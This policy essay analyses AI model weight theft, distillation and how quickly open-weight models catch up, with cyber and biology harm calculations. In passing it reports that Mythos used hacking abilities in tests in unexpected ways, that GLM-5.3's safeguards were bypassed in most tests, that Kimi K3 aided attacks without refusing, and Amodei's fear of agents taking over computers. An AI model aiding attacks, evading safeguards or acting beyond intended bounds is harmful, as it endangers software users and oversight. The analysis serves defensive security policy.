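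Efficiency gains at the historical rate cannot explain a lag of a few months. Epoch estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took about one eleventh as much computation to train as GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier. The two models score within two points of each other on Epoch's index. If the computation needed halves every eight months, a saving that large should take 28 months. Epoch labels its GPT-5 figure speculative, efficiency may have improved faster since 2023, and Kimi K2.5's score may overstate its ability. Still, the difference between 28 months and less than six is so large that something besides the general trend probably helped.

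American companies attribute the progress of Chinese laboratories to distillation. Anthropic described three campaigns in February 2026 and has separately reported 28.8 million queries by operators linked to Alibaba. Tom's Hardware notes that several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation is behind their progress.

Seeing what happens to the lag when distillation gets harder is a better test of how much models learn from it than counting queries, and by late 2026 that test had begun. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic strengthened its defences in October, and that DeepSeek is said to be struggling because American companies now hide more of their models' reasoning. It gives an estimate that Chinese models could fall nine months behind. However, the US has also tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia, and Z.ai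 has reportedly postponed releases because it lacks chips. If the lag grows, it will be hard to tell whether harder distillation or scarcer chips caused it. Smugglers also get around the chip controls. Gomes mentions a network, broken up by the US Department of Justice, that had moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips.

A distilled model may lack the skills that make the original dangerous. If a developer's filters block answers about how to attack software, a rival cannot train on those answers. The Decoder suggests in its headline that distillation may explain Kimi K3's low score on ExploitBench. Someone who steals the weights gets the blocked skills too. This difference between theft and distillation protects the public only until a rival develops the skills independently.

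Leaked methods are a fourth route, and companies have even less control over it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways know-how can leak. The experts they consulted thought that approaching people, for example to recruit an informant, was highly feasible for attackers of every level, from amateurs to the most capable states. An employee may also accidentally reveal something at a conference. The RAND researchers propose five levels of protection for methods, to match the five for weights, and accept that a company might reasonably aim for the fourth level for its weights and only the second for its methods. At the highest levels, companies would have to restrict where researchers travel and whom they talk to, which would be a serious handicap in competing for staff.

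Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that stolen methods could save an adversary years. This is a judgement, with much weaker support than the measured lags. A group that cannot train a large model would benefit from stolen methods only if some developer used them and then published the resulting model's weights. Guarding the weights also protects some of the methods, since a stolen model reveals part of how its developer made it.

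### Whether everyone gets the same thing

The best evidence for the objection is GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders of important software, because it could build complete, sophisticated attacks without human help. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Five months after the announcement, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that similarly capable models had arrived. GLM-5.3 was also good at building complete attacks by itself. A thief who stole Mythos Preview in April would have had a head start of less than six months over everyone else.

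Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that a rival's free model is dangerous. But their finding also means that Anthropic's lead was short, which companies don't usually like to advertise. A more serious doubt is whether GLM-5.3 is as capable as Mythos Preview. Counting back Barry's six to seven months from GLM-5.3's release in August gives January or February 2026, before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. Both findings can be true if GLM-5.3 can do the same kind of thing as Mythos Preview, but less reliably or against easier targets. That may be enough for a criminal with many possible victims, but a spy agency interested in one well-defended network might need the better model.

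When a company withholds a model completely, outsiders cannot measure how long competitors will take to match it. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra and the unreleased models that helped find weaknesses in encryption have no public scores for comparison. Epoch lists such models as one reason its estimate of the lag may be too low. These models are also among the most worth stealing, and the claim that others will match them soon is a guess based on how quickly followers caught up with earlier models.

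A developer that catches up doesn't have to publish its weights, either. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. That is a short delay, but a company that can wait two weeks for safety can also decide to wait a year. Other companies already withhold the weights of some of their best models. Epoch's data list Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Meta's Muse Spark as available only through their developers' services, although both companies have published the weights of other models.

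The objection holds if even one follower publishes its model's weights. If four developers each have a 70% chance of withholding a dangerous model and decide independently, the chance that all four do so is 24%. Their decisions are probably linked, since a Chinese regulator could stop several companies at once, and an accident with one open-weight model might frighten all of them. It would still be unwise to rely on every follower holding back for long.

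The objection also depends on who the others are, because the public doesn't get a capability when a second closed company develops it. OpenAI and Anthropic each found weaknesses in widely used encryption, so at least two companies had models that could help with such work, but neither offered that capability to customers. A thief would have been the first to have it without safeguards, however many careful companies already had it. Independent development at other closed companies therefore does little to support the objection unless one of them deploys its model carelessly or secures it poorly. It does give a thief another target, which is DeepMind's point about collective security.

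Theft could also shorten the lag, which critics who raise this objection treat as fixed. As far as the public knows, nobody stole and published a frontier model during the years researchers measured. If people did so regularly, the lag would shrink to the time between the theft and the upload. Security may therefore account for some of the months that critics cite as proof that it achieves little. It's impossible to say how many, since it's unclear how often anyone has tried to steal a model and publish it.

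### Careless people already have capable models

Preventing theft does nothing about people who download a free model and use it badly, and by the end of 2026 free models could do serious damage. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, studied the time between when a security fix is published and when it reaches users' computers. In their experiments, GLM-5.3 used published fixes to build working attacks on six recent releases of Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users, without human help and for about $1,000 of computing. A user could have lost files and passwords just by opening a malicious page.

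Safeguards on open-weight models do little to prevent misuse. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. When the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, it helped with attacks without refusing. Open-weight models are also often cheaper. AISI paid about $85 for a long run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 on a simulated network, and estimates a cost of $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got less far.

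A hacker who would be satisfied with GLM-5.3 has no reason to steal Claude. Better security at Anthropic or OpenAI does not reduce the harm such a hacker can cause, and money spent on fixing software faster probably prevents more damage.

Even if many others are running dangerous models, a theft can still add to the danger. Suppose 100 careless operators of free models each have a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster this year. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one disaster is 9.5%. Adding a thief with a better model and a 2% chance of causing a disaster raises the probability to 11.3%. That increase of 1.8 percentage points is small beside the existing danger, but it is nearly as large as the 2 points the thief would add if nobody else were running a dangerous model. The company he would steal from can do something about this added risk, though it has no control over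 the other 100 operators.

Stealing a model adds less risk once anyone can download an equally capable one. How well a company needs to guard a model therefore depends on how far it exceeds the best free model in the skills that make it dangerous. A small lead on a general index is a poor guide to the gap in those skills, as Kimi K3's results on ExploitBench show. A company could reasonably relax its protection of an old model when a free one matches it in hacking, biology and any other dangerous skills. Until then, the weights need protection, and a model its developer considers too dangerous to release may need it the longest.

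## What a few months of delay is worth

The main reply to the diffusion objection is that a dangerous capability will spread, but a delay can reduce the harm if people use the time to prepare. If a bank learns in January that criminals will have a powerful hacking tool by May, it can look for and fix flaws in its software before then, which would make the tool less useful to the criminals when they get it. If the bank does nothing until May, the delay only postpones the attack.

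### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this interval an "adaptation buffer". It starts when a capability first appears in a frontier model and ends when models with that capability are widely available. In between, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

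Toner was answering Hendrycks and colleagues, who want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists permanently. She thinks this is unrealistic because the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls so quickly, even as the cost of building the best model rises. She imagines nuclear bombs needing less and less uranium. Governments could at first watch the mines and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on AI would likewise become more invasive and less effective every year.

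Toner supports limited delay. Governments and companies can gain time to prepare for a capability by delaying its wide availability or by forecasting it sooner so that preparation starts earlier. Weight security helps with the delay. Toner notes that many people who argue for nonproliferation, when pressed, want measures such as a delay of a year or two before open release and protection of American models from Chinese theft. She says this is close to her own view.

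An undetected theft is especially damaging to the time defenders have to prepare, because they keep planning for the day an open-weight model catches up without knowing that the thief already has the capability.

Toner also says the strategy could fail if several threats arrive at once, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She is less hopeful about AI systems that escape human control, because society has no experience of adapting to anything like that. For that danger, delay is useful mainly because it gives researchers more time to work on safety.

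*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an earlier paper by Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), discusses what defenders would do with the time. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote it, had helped make the case for preventing theft two years before. The paper defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability while taking its existence and spread as given. It mentions leaks and theft among the reasons for adapting, since even a developer that never publishes its weights may lose them.

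Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving access. The company can make the attempt harder by keeping staff names and contact details off the internet (avoidance). It can train people to recognise such emails, so that fewer attempts succeed (defence). It can plan for the attempts that succeed, as a hospital does when it installs backup power in case someone disables the grid (remedy). These measures work equally well whether the criminal stole the model or downloaded a free one, so they are useful even if the developer's security fails.

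Society is slow to respond to new dangers. Bernardi and colleagues point out that it took decades to act against smoking after the dangers were widely understood. They recommend staged release, in which a company gives a new model to a few users first so that others have time to prepare. That only works if nobody steals the weights during the first stage.

### A rough calculation

The harm a theft adds depends on how quickly defenders adapt and how soon free models match the stolen one. The calculation below uses invented numbers for illustration.

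Suppose a stolen model has a capability that would cause harm of h per month if everyone had it today, and that this rate falls linearly to zero over A months as defenders adapt. Open-weight models match the stolen model after L months, where L is no greater than A. Until then, only the thief has the capability, and he causes a share s of the harm that open availability would cause. After that, the theft adds no harm, because everyone has the capability.

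The theft then adds s × h × (L − L²/2A). The first term is L months of harm at the full rate, and the second subtracts the harm that defenders prevent by adapting during those months. Later, open availability causes h × (A − L)²/2A, whether or not there was a theft.

If defenders need 12 months and free models catch up after four, the theft adds 3.33sh of harm and open availability then causes 2.67h. A quiet thief who causes a tenth of the harm that everyone together would (s = 0.1) adds harm equal to 12.5% of what open availability causes, and a thief who publishes the weights (s = 1) adds 125%. The first four months are a third of the year but contain more than half of the possible harm, because defenders have done the least by then.

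| Months to adapt (A) | Lag in months (L) | Theft adds | Later open availability causes | Increase from a quiet thief | Increase from publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 2.63sh | 3.38h | 8% | 78% |
| 12 | 4 | 3.33sh | 2.67h | 12.5% | 125% |
| 12 | 7 | 4.96sh | 1.04h | 48% | 476% |
| 36 | 4 | 3.78sh | 14.2h | 2.7% | 27% |

Researchers have measured lags of roughly three to seven months. As the lag grows across that range, the relative importance of a theft grows sixfold. If defenders take three years instead of one, the theft does slightly more harm, but it accounts for a much smaller share of the total because free models keep causing damage long afterwards.

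If defenders never adapt, the theft adds 4sh of harm, and free models cause h every month indefinitely. Three years after the theft, free models have caused 32h. Publishing the stolen weights would have added 12.5% to that total, or a quiet thief little more than 1%. Preventing the theft is still worthwhile because it prevents four months of harm, but it doesn't reduce the harm from free models.

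The result is worse if defenders eventually adapt but don't start until the capability is public. They then suffer 6h in total whether it becomes public through a theft in January or an open release in May, so security delays the harm by four months without reducing it.

A thief who keeps his access is more dangerous than one who steals once. Suppose the developer finishes a new model every four months and each one brings weaknesses that defenders must deal with separately. A single theft adds 3.33sh, while a thief who stays inside the company's systems for three years takes nine models and adds 30sh, and defenders never catch up. So detecting an intruder late is much better than never detecting him.

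The assumption that harm falls steadily is least plausible for spies, who can use a flaw for a long time before defenders know about it and can adapt. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) describes a suspected Chinese espionage group that exploited a flaw in VMware's server software for more than two months before Broadcom, which owns VMware, released a fix. A state with a stolen model could use it to look for more such flaws and exploit each one sparingly.

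### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders to give them time to find and fix flaws before others had anything similar.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 12 launch partners, including Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also received access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company added about 150 more organisations in June, in over 15 countries and in industries such as power, water and healthcare. In October, Anthropic moved the partners into a broader programme with three tiers of access that security professionals can apply for.

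Anthropic wrote in June that it expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. If its own researchers were right in September about GLM-5.3, the free Chinese model, at least one company had such a model sooner.

Finding flaws was the easy part. The partners needed only about a month to find their 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (22 May 2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two versions before. Companies using a weaker model, the generally available Claude Opus 4.7, also repaired their own code quickly, patching over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

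Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably covers only patched flaws, so it leaves out the slowest cases. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up.

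The backlog then grew. As of May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities and knew of 97 patches, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). The share patched had doubled to 12%, but over those months Anthropic sent about 650 reports a month and maintainers fixed about 100. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the remaining 4,458.

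However, many of those reports do not need a fix. More than half of the reports went to maintainers without an independent check. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck analyzed Anthropic's public ledger and found 1,654 duplicates, 419 entries that Anthropic had withdrawn, and only 217 flaws marked as fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, examined 34 of the 45 reports he received and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities. Sorting out false alarms takes time that maintainers could spend on patches.

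In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained that Anthropic would not release details and expected people to trust it. Anthropic has a reasonable excuse, since describing a flaw before users have the fix would help attackers. By industry convention, people who find a flaw usually wait 90 days before publishing it, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. But 90 days is about the shortest measured lag between closed and free models, so a buffer of three or four months can end before the normal disclosure process for a single flaw does.

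Bruce Schneier, a security expert, also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, the restriction gained little time, because attackers could already use something as good. The evidence is mixed. *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026) describes research by the security firm AISLE in which free models detected several of the flaws that Anthropic had advertised, but the researchers had given the models the relevant code. Spencer Whitman of Gray Swan, another security company, told Nolan that the hard part is finding the weak point among millions of lines of code and confirming that it leads to a real attack. AISLE's result suggests that experts could already do some of what Mythos Preview did, but it doesn't show that amateurs could.

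The months since April still had value for the organisations that used them, even though it may have been impossible by late June to confine these abilities to well-meaning users. Some commentators thought that was already settled. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, read a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as an admission that nobody could do so any longer.

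Nolan reports that some open-source developers objected to the restriction because only Anthropic's chosen partners could use the delay. A general release would have let every defender look for flaws, but it would also have given attackers the model. Maintainers were already short of people to write patches, so more reports would mostly have lengthened the queue.

The restriction also failed to keep outsiders away from the model. On 23 April, barely two weeks after the launch, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some had reached it, apparently by guessing its location. Despite the headline, they gained access to the model but did not steal its weights.

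### From a patch to a safe computer

A software flaw can still do harm until users install the fix. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers release a fix, and it warns that a release does not guarantee that the fix is widely installed. Its totals therefore do not measure how long the people who rely on the software remained exposed.

Releasing a fix can increase the danger for people who are slow to install it, and not only in experiments like the one with GLM-5.3 and Firefox. Help Net Security reports that Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant found at least one criminal or state operation that no longer needs a human to turn a new patch into a working attack. If defenders find thousands of flaws and users install the fixes late, those users could be worse off than before.

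Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft had released more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by mid-November, or nearly 500 a month, compared with about 100 a month in 2025. It attributes the increase to AI tools. Companies then have to test these fixes and install them on their machines.

Software makers and governments have started to change how they handle security flaws. Oracle now issues its main security updates monthly instead of quarterly, according to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026), while the American standards agency NIST no longer analyses every reported flaw in detail and concentrates on the most important ones. In November the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies three days to fix one flaw that attackers were already exploiting. The team behind OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely, will release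 fixes more often because other researchers have repeatedly rediscovered bugs that AI tools had found. Those rediscoveries are good evidence that defenders cannot rely on a known flaw going unnoticed by others.

Garrity told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that reported vulnerabilities rose sharply in the first half of 2026, but the number that attackers exploited did not grow from the year before. According to Hackaday, CISA listed only about 200 of the roughly 95,000 vulnerabilities catalogued by mid-November as exploited. These figures suggest that h, the monthly harm in the calculation, may be lower than the companies' warnings imply, which would reduce the value of both preventing theft and adaptation. But the half-year figures come from before GLM-5.3 was available, and CISA can list only the attacks that somebody noticed.

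Defenders have adapted successfully before. Richard Barnes, a security researcher who has worked with Mythos, told Conger of the *New York Times* that tools called fuzzers made breaking into online systems much easier about a decade ago. Technology companies began using fuzzers on their own systems and eventually prevented most of the attacks, though this may have taken longer than a few months.

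### EternalBlue

The best-documented case of a stolen hacking capability is EternalBlue, a tool the NSA built to exploit a flaw it had found in Microsoft's Windows. The tool could run an attacker's program on other people's computers. The NSA kept the flaw secret from Microsoft for more than five years although, according to a passage quoted in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), it knew "the widespread havoc it could wreak if it ever got loose". *Software is infrastructure* (2025) gives the dates and the damage.

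| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| By February 2016 | Chinese groups have the flaw and possibly some of the NSA's tools, as the security firm Symantec later finds |
| February 2017 | The NSA tells Microsoft about the flaw |
| March 2017 | Microsoft releases a patch |
| April 2017 | A group called the Shadow Brokers publishes EternalBlue |
| May 2017 | The WannaCry ransomware infects over 300,000 computers in 150 countries and causes about $4 billion in damage |
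| 27 June 2017 | NotPetya, malware aimed at Ukraine that destroys data, causes over $10 billion in damage |

The Chinese groups and the Shadow Brokers match the two kinds of thief in the calculation, one who keeps what they took secret and one who publishes it. The Chinese groups could exploit the flaw for more than a year without causing any publicly known damage on the scale of WannaCry. After the Shadow Brokers published the tool, anyone could use it, and the two attacks followed within three months.

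Microsoft released a patch within weeks of learning of the flaw, and before the exploit became public. The patch was about two months old when WannaCry struck and more than three months old when NotPetya struck, but many organisations had not installed it. Some probably had machines that they could not easily switch off, or old software that might stop working after an update.

Adaptation is therefore unlikely to follow a straight line. Suppose that 80% of the exposed computers become safe evenly over six months and the other 20% never do, with free models four months behind. A theft adds 2.93sh. Open availability causes 1.87h in the remaining eight months of the year, 86% of it from the computers that nobody ever fixes. A longer delay would protect few of them. Their owners need help installing updates or replacing old equipment, which a company's security doesn't provide.

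Writers on AI expected this pattern early. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes a fictional attack called WannaLaugh, in which AI that finds flaws at first makes large companies' systems safer. Criminals adopt it a year or two later. Up-to-date computers mostly resist their ransomware, but older phones, laptops and household devices stay vulnerable. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) similarly concludes that in real attacks, AI helps attackers exploit existing gaps on a larger scale but does not yet get them into systems with sound basic security.

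Nolan compares Mythos with the leaked NSA tools to warn that even a government's hacking capabilities can end up with criminals. The comparison is fair about how such tools leak and who suffers. It understates the problem in one respect, because a patch could close the particular flaws that EternalBlue exploited, while a stolen model can keep searching for new ones. Nolan adds that a person had to decide to use EternalBlue, whereas Mythos sometimes used its hacking abilities in tests in ways that its developer had not expected.

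EternalBlue was worse than a theft of model weights in other respects. It was small and ran on ordinary computers, while a frontier model needs a server that is expensive to rent. For years, the NSA's secrecy also kept Microsoft from fixing the flaw. A developer whose weights are stolen can keep using the model to help defenders and, if it detects the theft, can warn them to hurry.

### Biological defences

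A few months of delay helps much less against biological weapons. Software companies can repair a flaw before anyone attacks it and send the repair over the internet, but most biological defences require factories, laboratories or clinical trials.

Toner, who says she is no expert in the field, suggests several defences. The quickest is to stockpile masks and other protective equipment, which governments could buy within months if they don't all order at once, as they did in early 2020. Better disease monitoring could also start within months where laboratories already exist, though it only detects an outbreak after it has begun.

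Toner also suggests requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences. Some already do, so a government could extend the practice fairly quickly by law. But a customer turned away by one supplier can try another, so screening works only if nearly every supplier takes part. Screening rules are also politically fragile. Her example is the rules in President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

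Medicines take the longest. The first Covid-19 vaccines came extraordinarily fast, but they still reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. Developers could not start until they knew which virus to target. Toner would prefer vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens, because researchers can develop those in advance. But that can also be slow, and researchers have been working on a universal flu vaccine for decades.

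If biological defences need five years and free models catch up after four months, publishing a stolen model adds only 15% to the harm from later open availability, and a thief who keeps it private adds 1.5%. Four months of h may still be a great deal of harm, because h averages over a small chance of an enormous disaster. But the argument that defenders will use those months is weak, because most of what they need would still be years away.

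It isn't clear whether this buffer has begun. Toner thought in 2025 that it had, at least for known diseases, because OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create biological threats. The laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues published a year later found no such help, but it tested older models than those of late 2026.

Nobody has measured the lag in biology, and it could also be much longer than four months there. If enough developers of open-weight models filtered dangerous biology out of their training data to keep those models two years behind, publishing a stolen model would add 178% instead of 15%, and defenders would have time to finish some of the slower work. Weight security could then prevent more harm in biology than in computing, but only while every capable developer of open-weight models kept filtering out that knowledge.

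## What theft and security each cost a careful developer's lead

Some thieves would want a model mainly as a research tool. AI companies use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyse the results, so a rival that stole one could build its next model sooner. This is also a reply to the objection that capabilities spread anyway, because by the time a free model is as good, the thief may have used the stolen one to start building something better.

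If the thief is less careful than the developer, the theft makes both current and future models more dangerous. It also leaves the careful developer less time for safety work before a careless rival catches up. But security slows research, so a developer that guards its weights closely can lose its lead to rivals that steal nothing.

### Why a lead matters for safety

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). One reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. He thought equally misaligned but more capable agents could do catastrophic damage, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of them might be able to take over computers across the whole internet.

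People proposed slowing down as early as 2023, but Amodei thinks it made little sense then. Models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could not have learned much from them about preventing misbehavior. Current models do misbehave in ways researchers can study. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk, provided companies used the time to work on alignment.

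A company that slows down alone uses up its lead. If it is six months ahead of a careless rival, it can spend six months on safety before the rival has an equally capable model. If a theft cuts that lead to three months, the company can still take the full six, but the careless rival will have the better model for the last three.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that version 3.0, in force since February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. After a theft that wiped out its lead, Anthropic could therefore continue development even with inadequate safeguards.

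Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives another reason for a careful company to stay ahead. He says that when people turn down other employers because Anthropic has a responsible practice, those employers become more interested in adopting it, and that this works better for the leading company. But he concedes that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. Protecting a company's lead is good for safety only if its influence on other companies' practices outweighs that acceleration, and Amodei, as Anthropic's CEO, is not a neutral judge of whether it does.

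How much protecting a company's lead helps safety also depends on what the company does with that lead. Amodei says Anthropic has given up substantial parts of its lead several times. In November he announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this almost laughably short. On his optimistic assumption that six more generations of models separate the start of full self-improvement from the dangerous level, the waits would add up to 12 weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the waiting period could grow over time. If it doesn't, and leading companies use so little of their lead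 to slow down, protecting that lead does less for safety than Amodei hopes.

### How much faster a thief's research would go

The research multiplier, m, is how many times faster the thief's research goes with the stolen model than with the tools it already had. In T months the thief does research that would have taken mT months at its old pace, so it gains (m − 1)T extra months of progress.

Suppose the thief uses the model for four months, about as long as free models have taken to match closed ones on general tests. The thief gains 0.8 months with a multiplier of 1.2, and 16 months with a multiplier of 5. The multiplier of 5 comes from Banerjee, who imagines a future GPT-8 that OpenAI uses only internally and that makes AI research five times as fast. He thinks that stealing such a model would make it much easier for a lagging country to overtake its rivals.

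The best evidence on real multipliers comes from METR, a California nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. Its researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data and staff for 11 weeks and published their findings on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they found that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on an index of test scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause.

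Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with a lot of uncertainty. If 80% of the extra 0.9 comes from AI, AI alone makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025. That is a large effect, but much smaller than Banerjee's hypothetical factor of five.

The true figure could be lower. METR's index covers tasks that are easy to check, and models may have improved more on these than on real work. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who says that publishing the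 causes of the speed-up might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. If he is right, a thief might find some of Anthropic's internal documents as useful for research as its weights.

Estimates of how much AI R&D is accelerating have been rising. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic put the acceleration at 1.5 or more when it released Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report. A later estimate, for Anthropic's Haiku model, was about 1.7. METR's estimate was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. METR also saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though it has little confidence in this conclusion and changed its mind several times during the investigation.

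In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure, saying the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report, partly because the sample was small and partly because people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

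Even if the employees are right, the company as a whole could still be moving only twice as fast. Under Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, if a share f of the work becomes k times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes 1/(1 − f + f/k) times as fast. When half the work becomes 12 times as fast, the whole becomes only 1.85 times as fast, because researchers still have to wait for the other half, such as experiments that take days to run. For the whole to become 5 times as fast, 87% of the work would have to become 12 times as fast.

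### Why the thief would gain less than the developer

A thief can already download a free AI model or buy access to a commercial one, which lowers its multiplier relative to Anthropic's. Suppose those tools make its research 1.4 times as fast as it would be with the tools of 2024 and 2025, while the stolen model would make it 1.7 times as fast. Then m is 1.7 divided by 1.4, or about 1.2. The 1.4 figure is a guess, but it suggests that the low end of the calculation is closer to present conditions than the high end.

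A shortage of chips would lower the multiplier further, mainly by delaying experiments. Running the stolen model would take relatively few chips. At the server speed and rental price assumed earlier, a laboratory could run 1,000 copies as research assistants, each producing 20 tokens a second, on 20 servers for about $4.2 million a year. But many of the experiments those assistants proposed would need large numbers of chips. If waiting for experiments takes up three quarters of the laboratory's research time instead of half, making the rest 12 times as fast gives a multiplier of only 1.3.

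The thief also lacks the developer's training data and its researchers' experience. But the weights have other research uses that the multiplier leaves out. A company that has them can distill the model without accounts on the developer's service, generating as many answers as its own machines allow. It can also continue training the stolen model instead of training one from scratch. A laboratory nine months behind could therefore have a frontier model within days of the theft, even if it could not build the next one any faster.

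The gain also depends on when the theft happens. METR based its estimate on unreleased Anthropic models whose training runs ended in July, in August to September, and in September to October 2026. Someone who stole such a model as soon as it was finished might have it for seven months instead of four before a free model matched it. The gain would then be 1.4 months with a multiplier of 1.2 and 28 months with a multiplier of 5. But Anthropic finished new models so quickly that a thief who broke in only once would soon be using an older model than Anthropic's own researchers were.

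A developer's efforts to slow down can make its models more useful to steal. A thief has no reason to observe Anthropic's 14-day wait. UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* reports that Amodei also wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. If a rival stole a new model at the start of a 90-day wait, it could use the model for research for about three months before the developer was allowed to do the same. If the model made research 5 times as fast, the rival would gain 12 extra months of progress, but at 1.2 times as fast it would gain little more than two weeks. A law that slows down careful companies therefore needs to be accompanied by strong weight security, at least once models speed up research by much more than they do now.

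### What security does to research

According to Free Press Journal, Brianna Rosen, the former White House official who rated both companies' security, told the *Financial Times* that better protection would require isolating their systems from outside networks, controlling their suppliers more tightly and restricting what employees can reach. These measures could also slow the development of their models.

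In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, points out that restricting access to the weights makes it harder for employees without access to contribute. When each team knows only about its own part of the work, fewer people can spot a mistake or suggest an improvement. Even ordinary measures, such as a company phone or a second login step, annoy people. Researchers who find the rules unbearable can join a nearby competitor or leave the country.

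AI companies may be unable to copy some methods from military projects. Brundage thinks American AI companies could not require every employee to have a government security clearance, because so many of the people they depend on are not citizens. A company that imposed such a rule could destroy the advantage it was trying to protect.

Nobody has published a good measurement of the total slowdown, but Anthropic has disclosed one delay. It moved the start of its next model's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, from November 2026 to January 2027. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, says the delay will last at least six weeks and that Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied by January. Amodei said the company would use the time to strengthen security and improve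 alignment, and that he was not responding to a particular incident.

Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over a competitor, and about an eighth to a quarter of a 6 to 12 month lead over a Chinese company.

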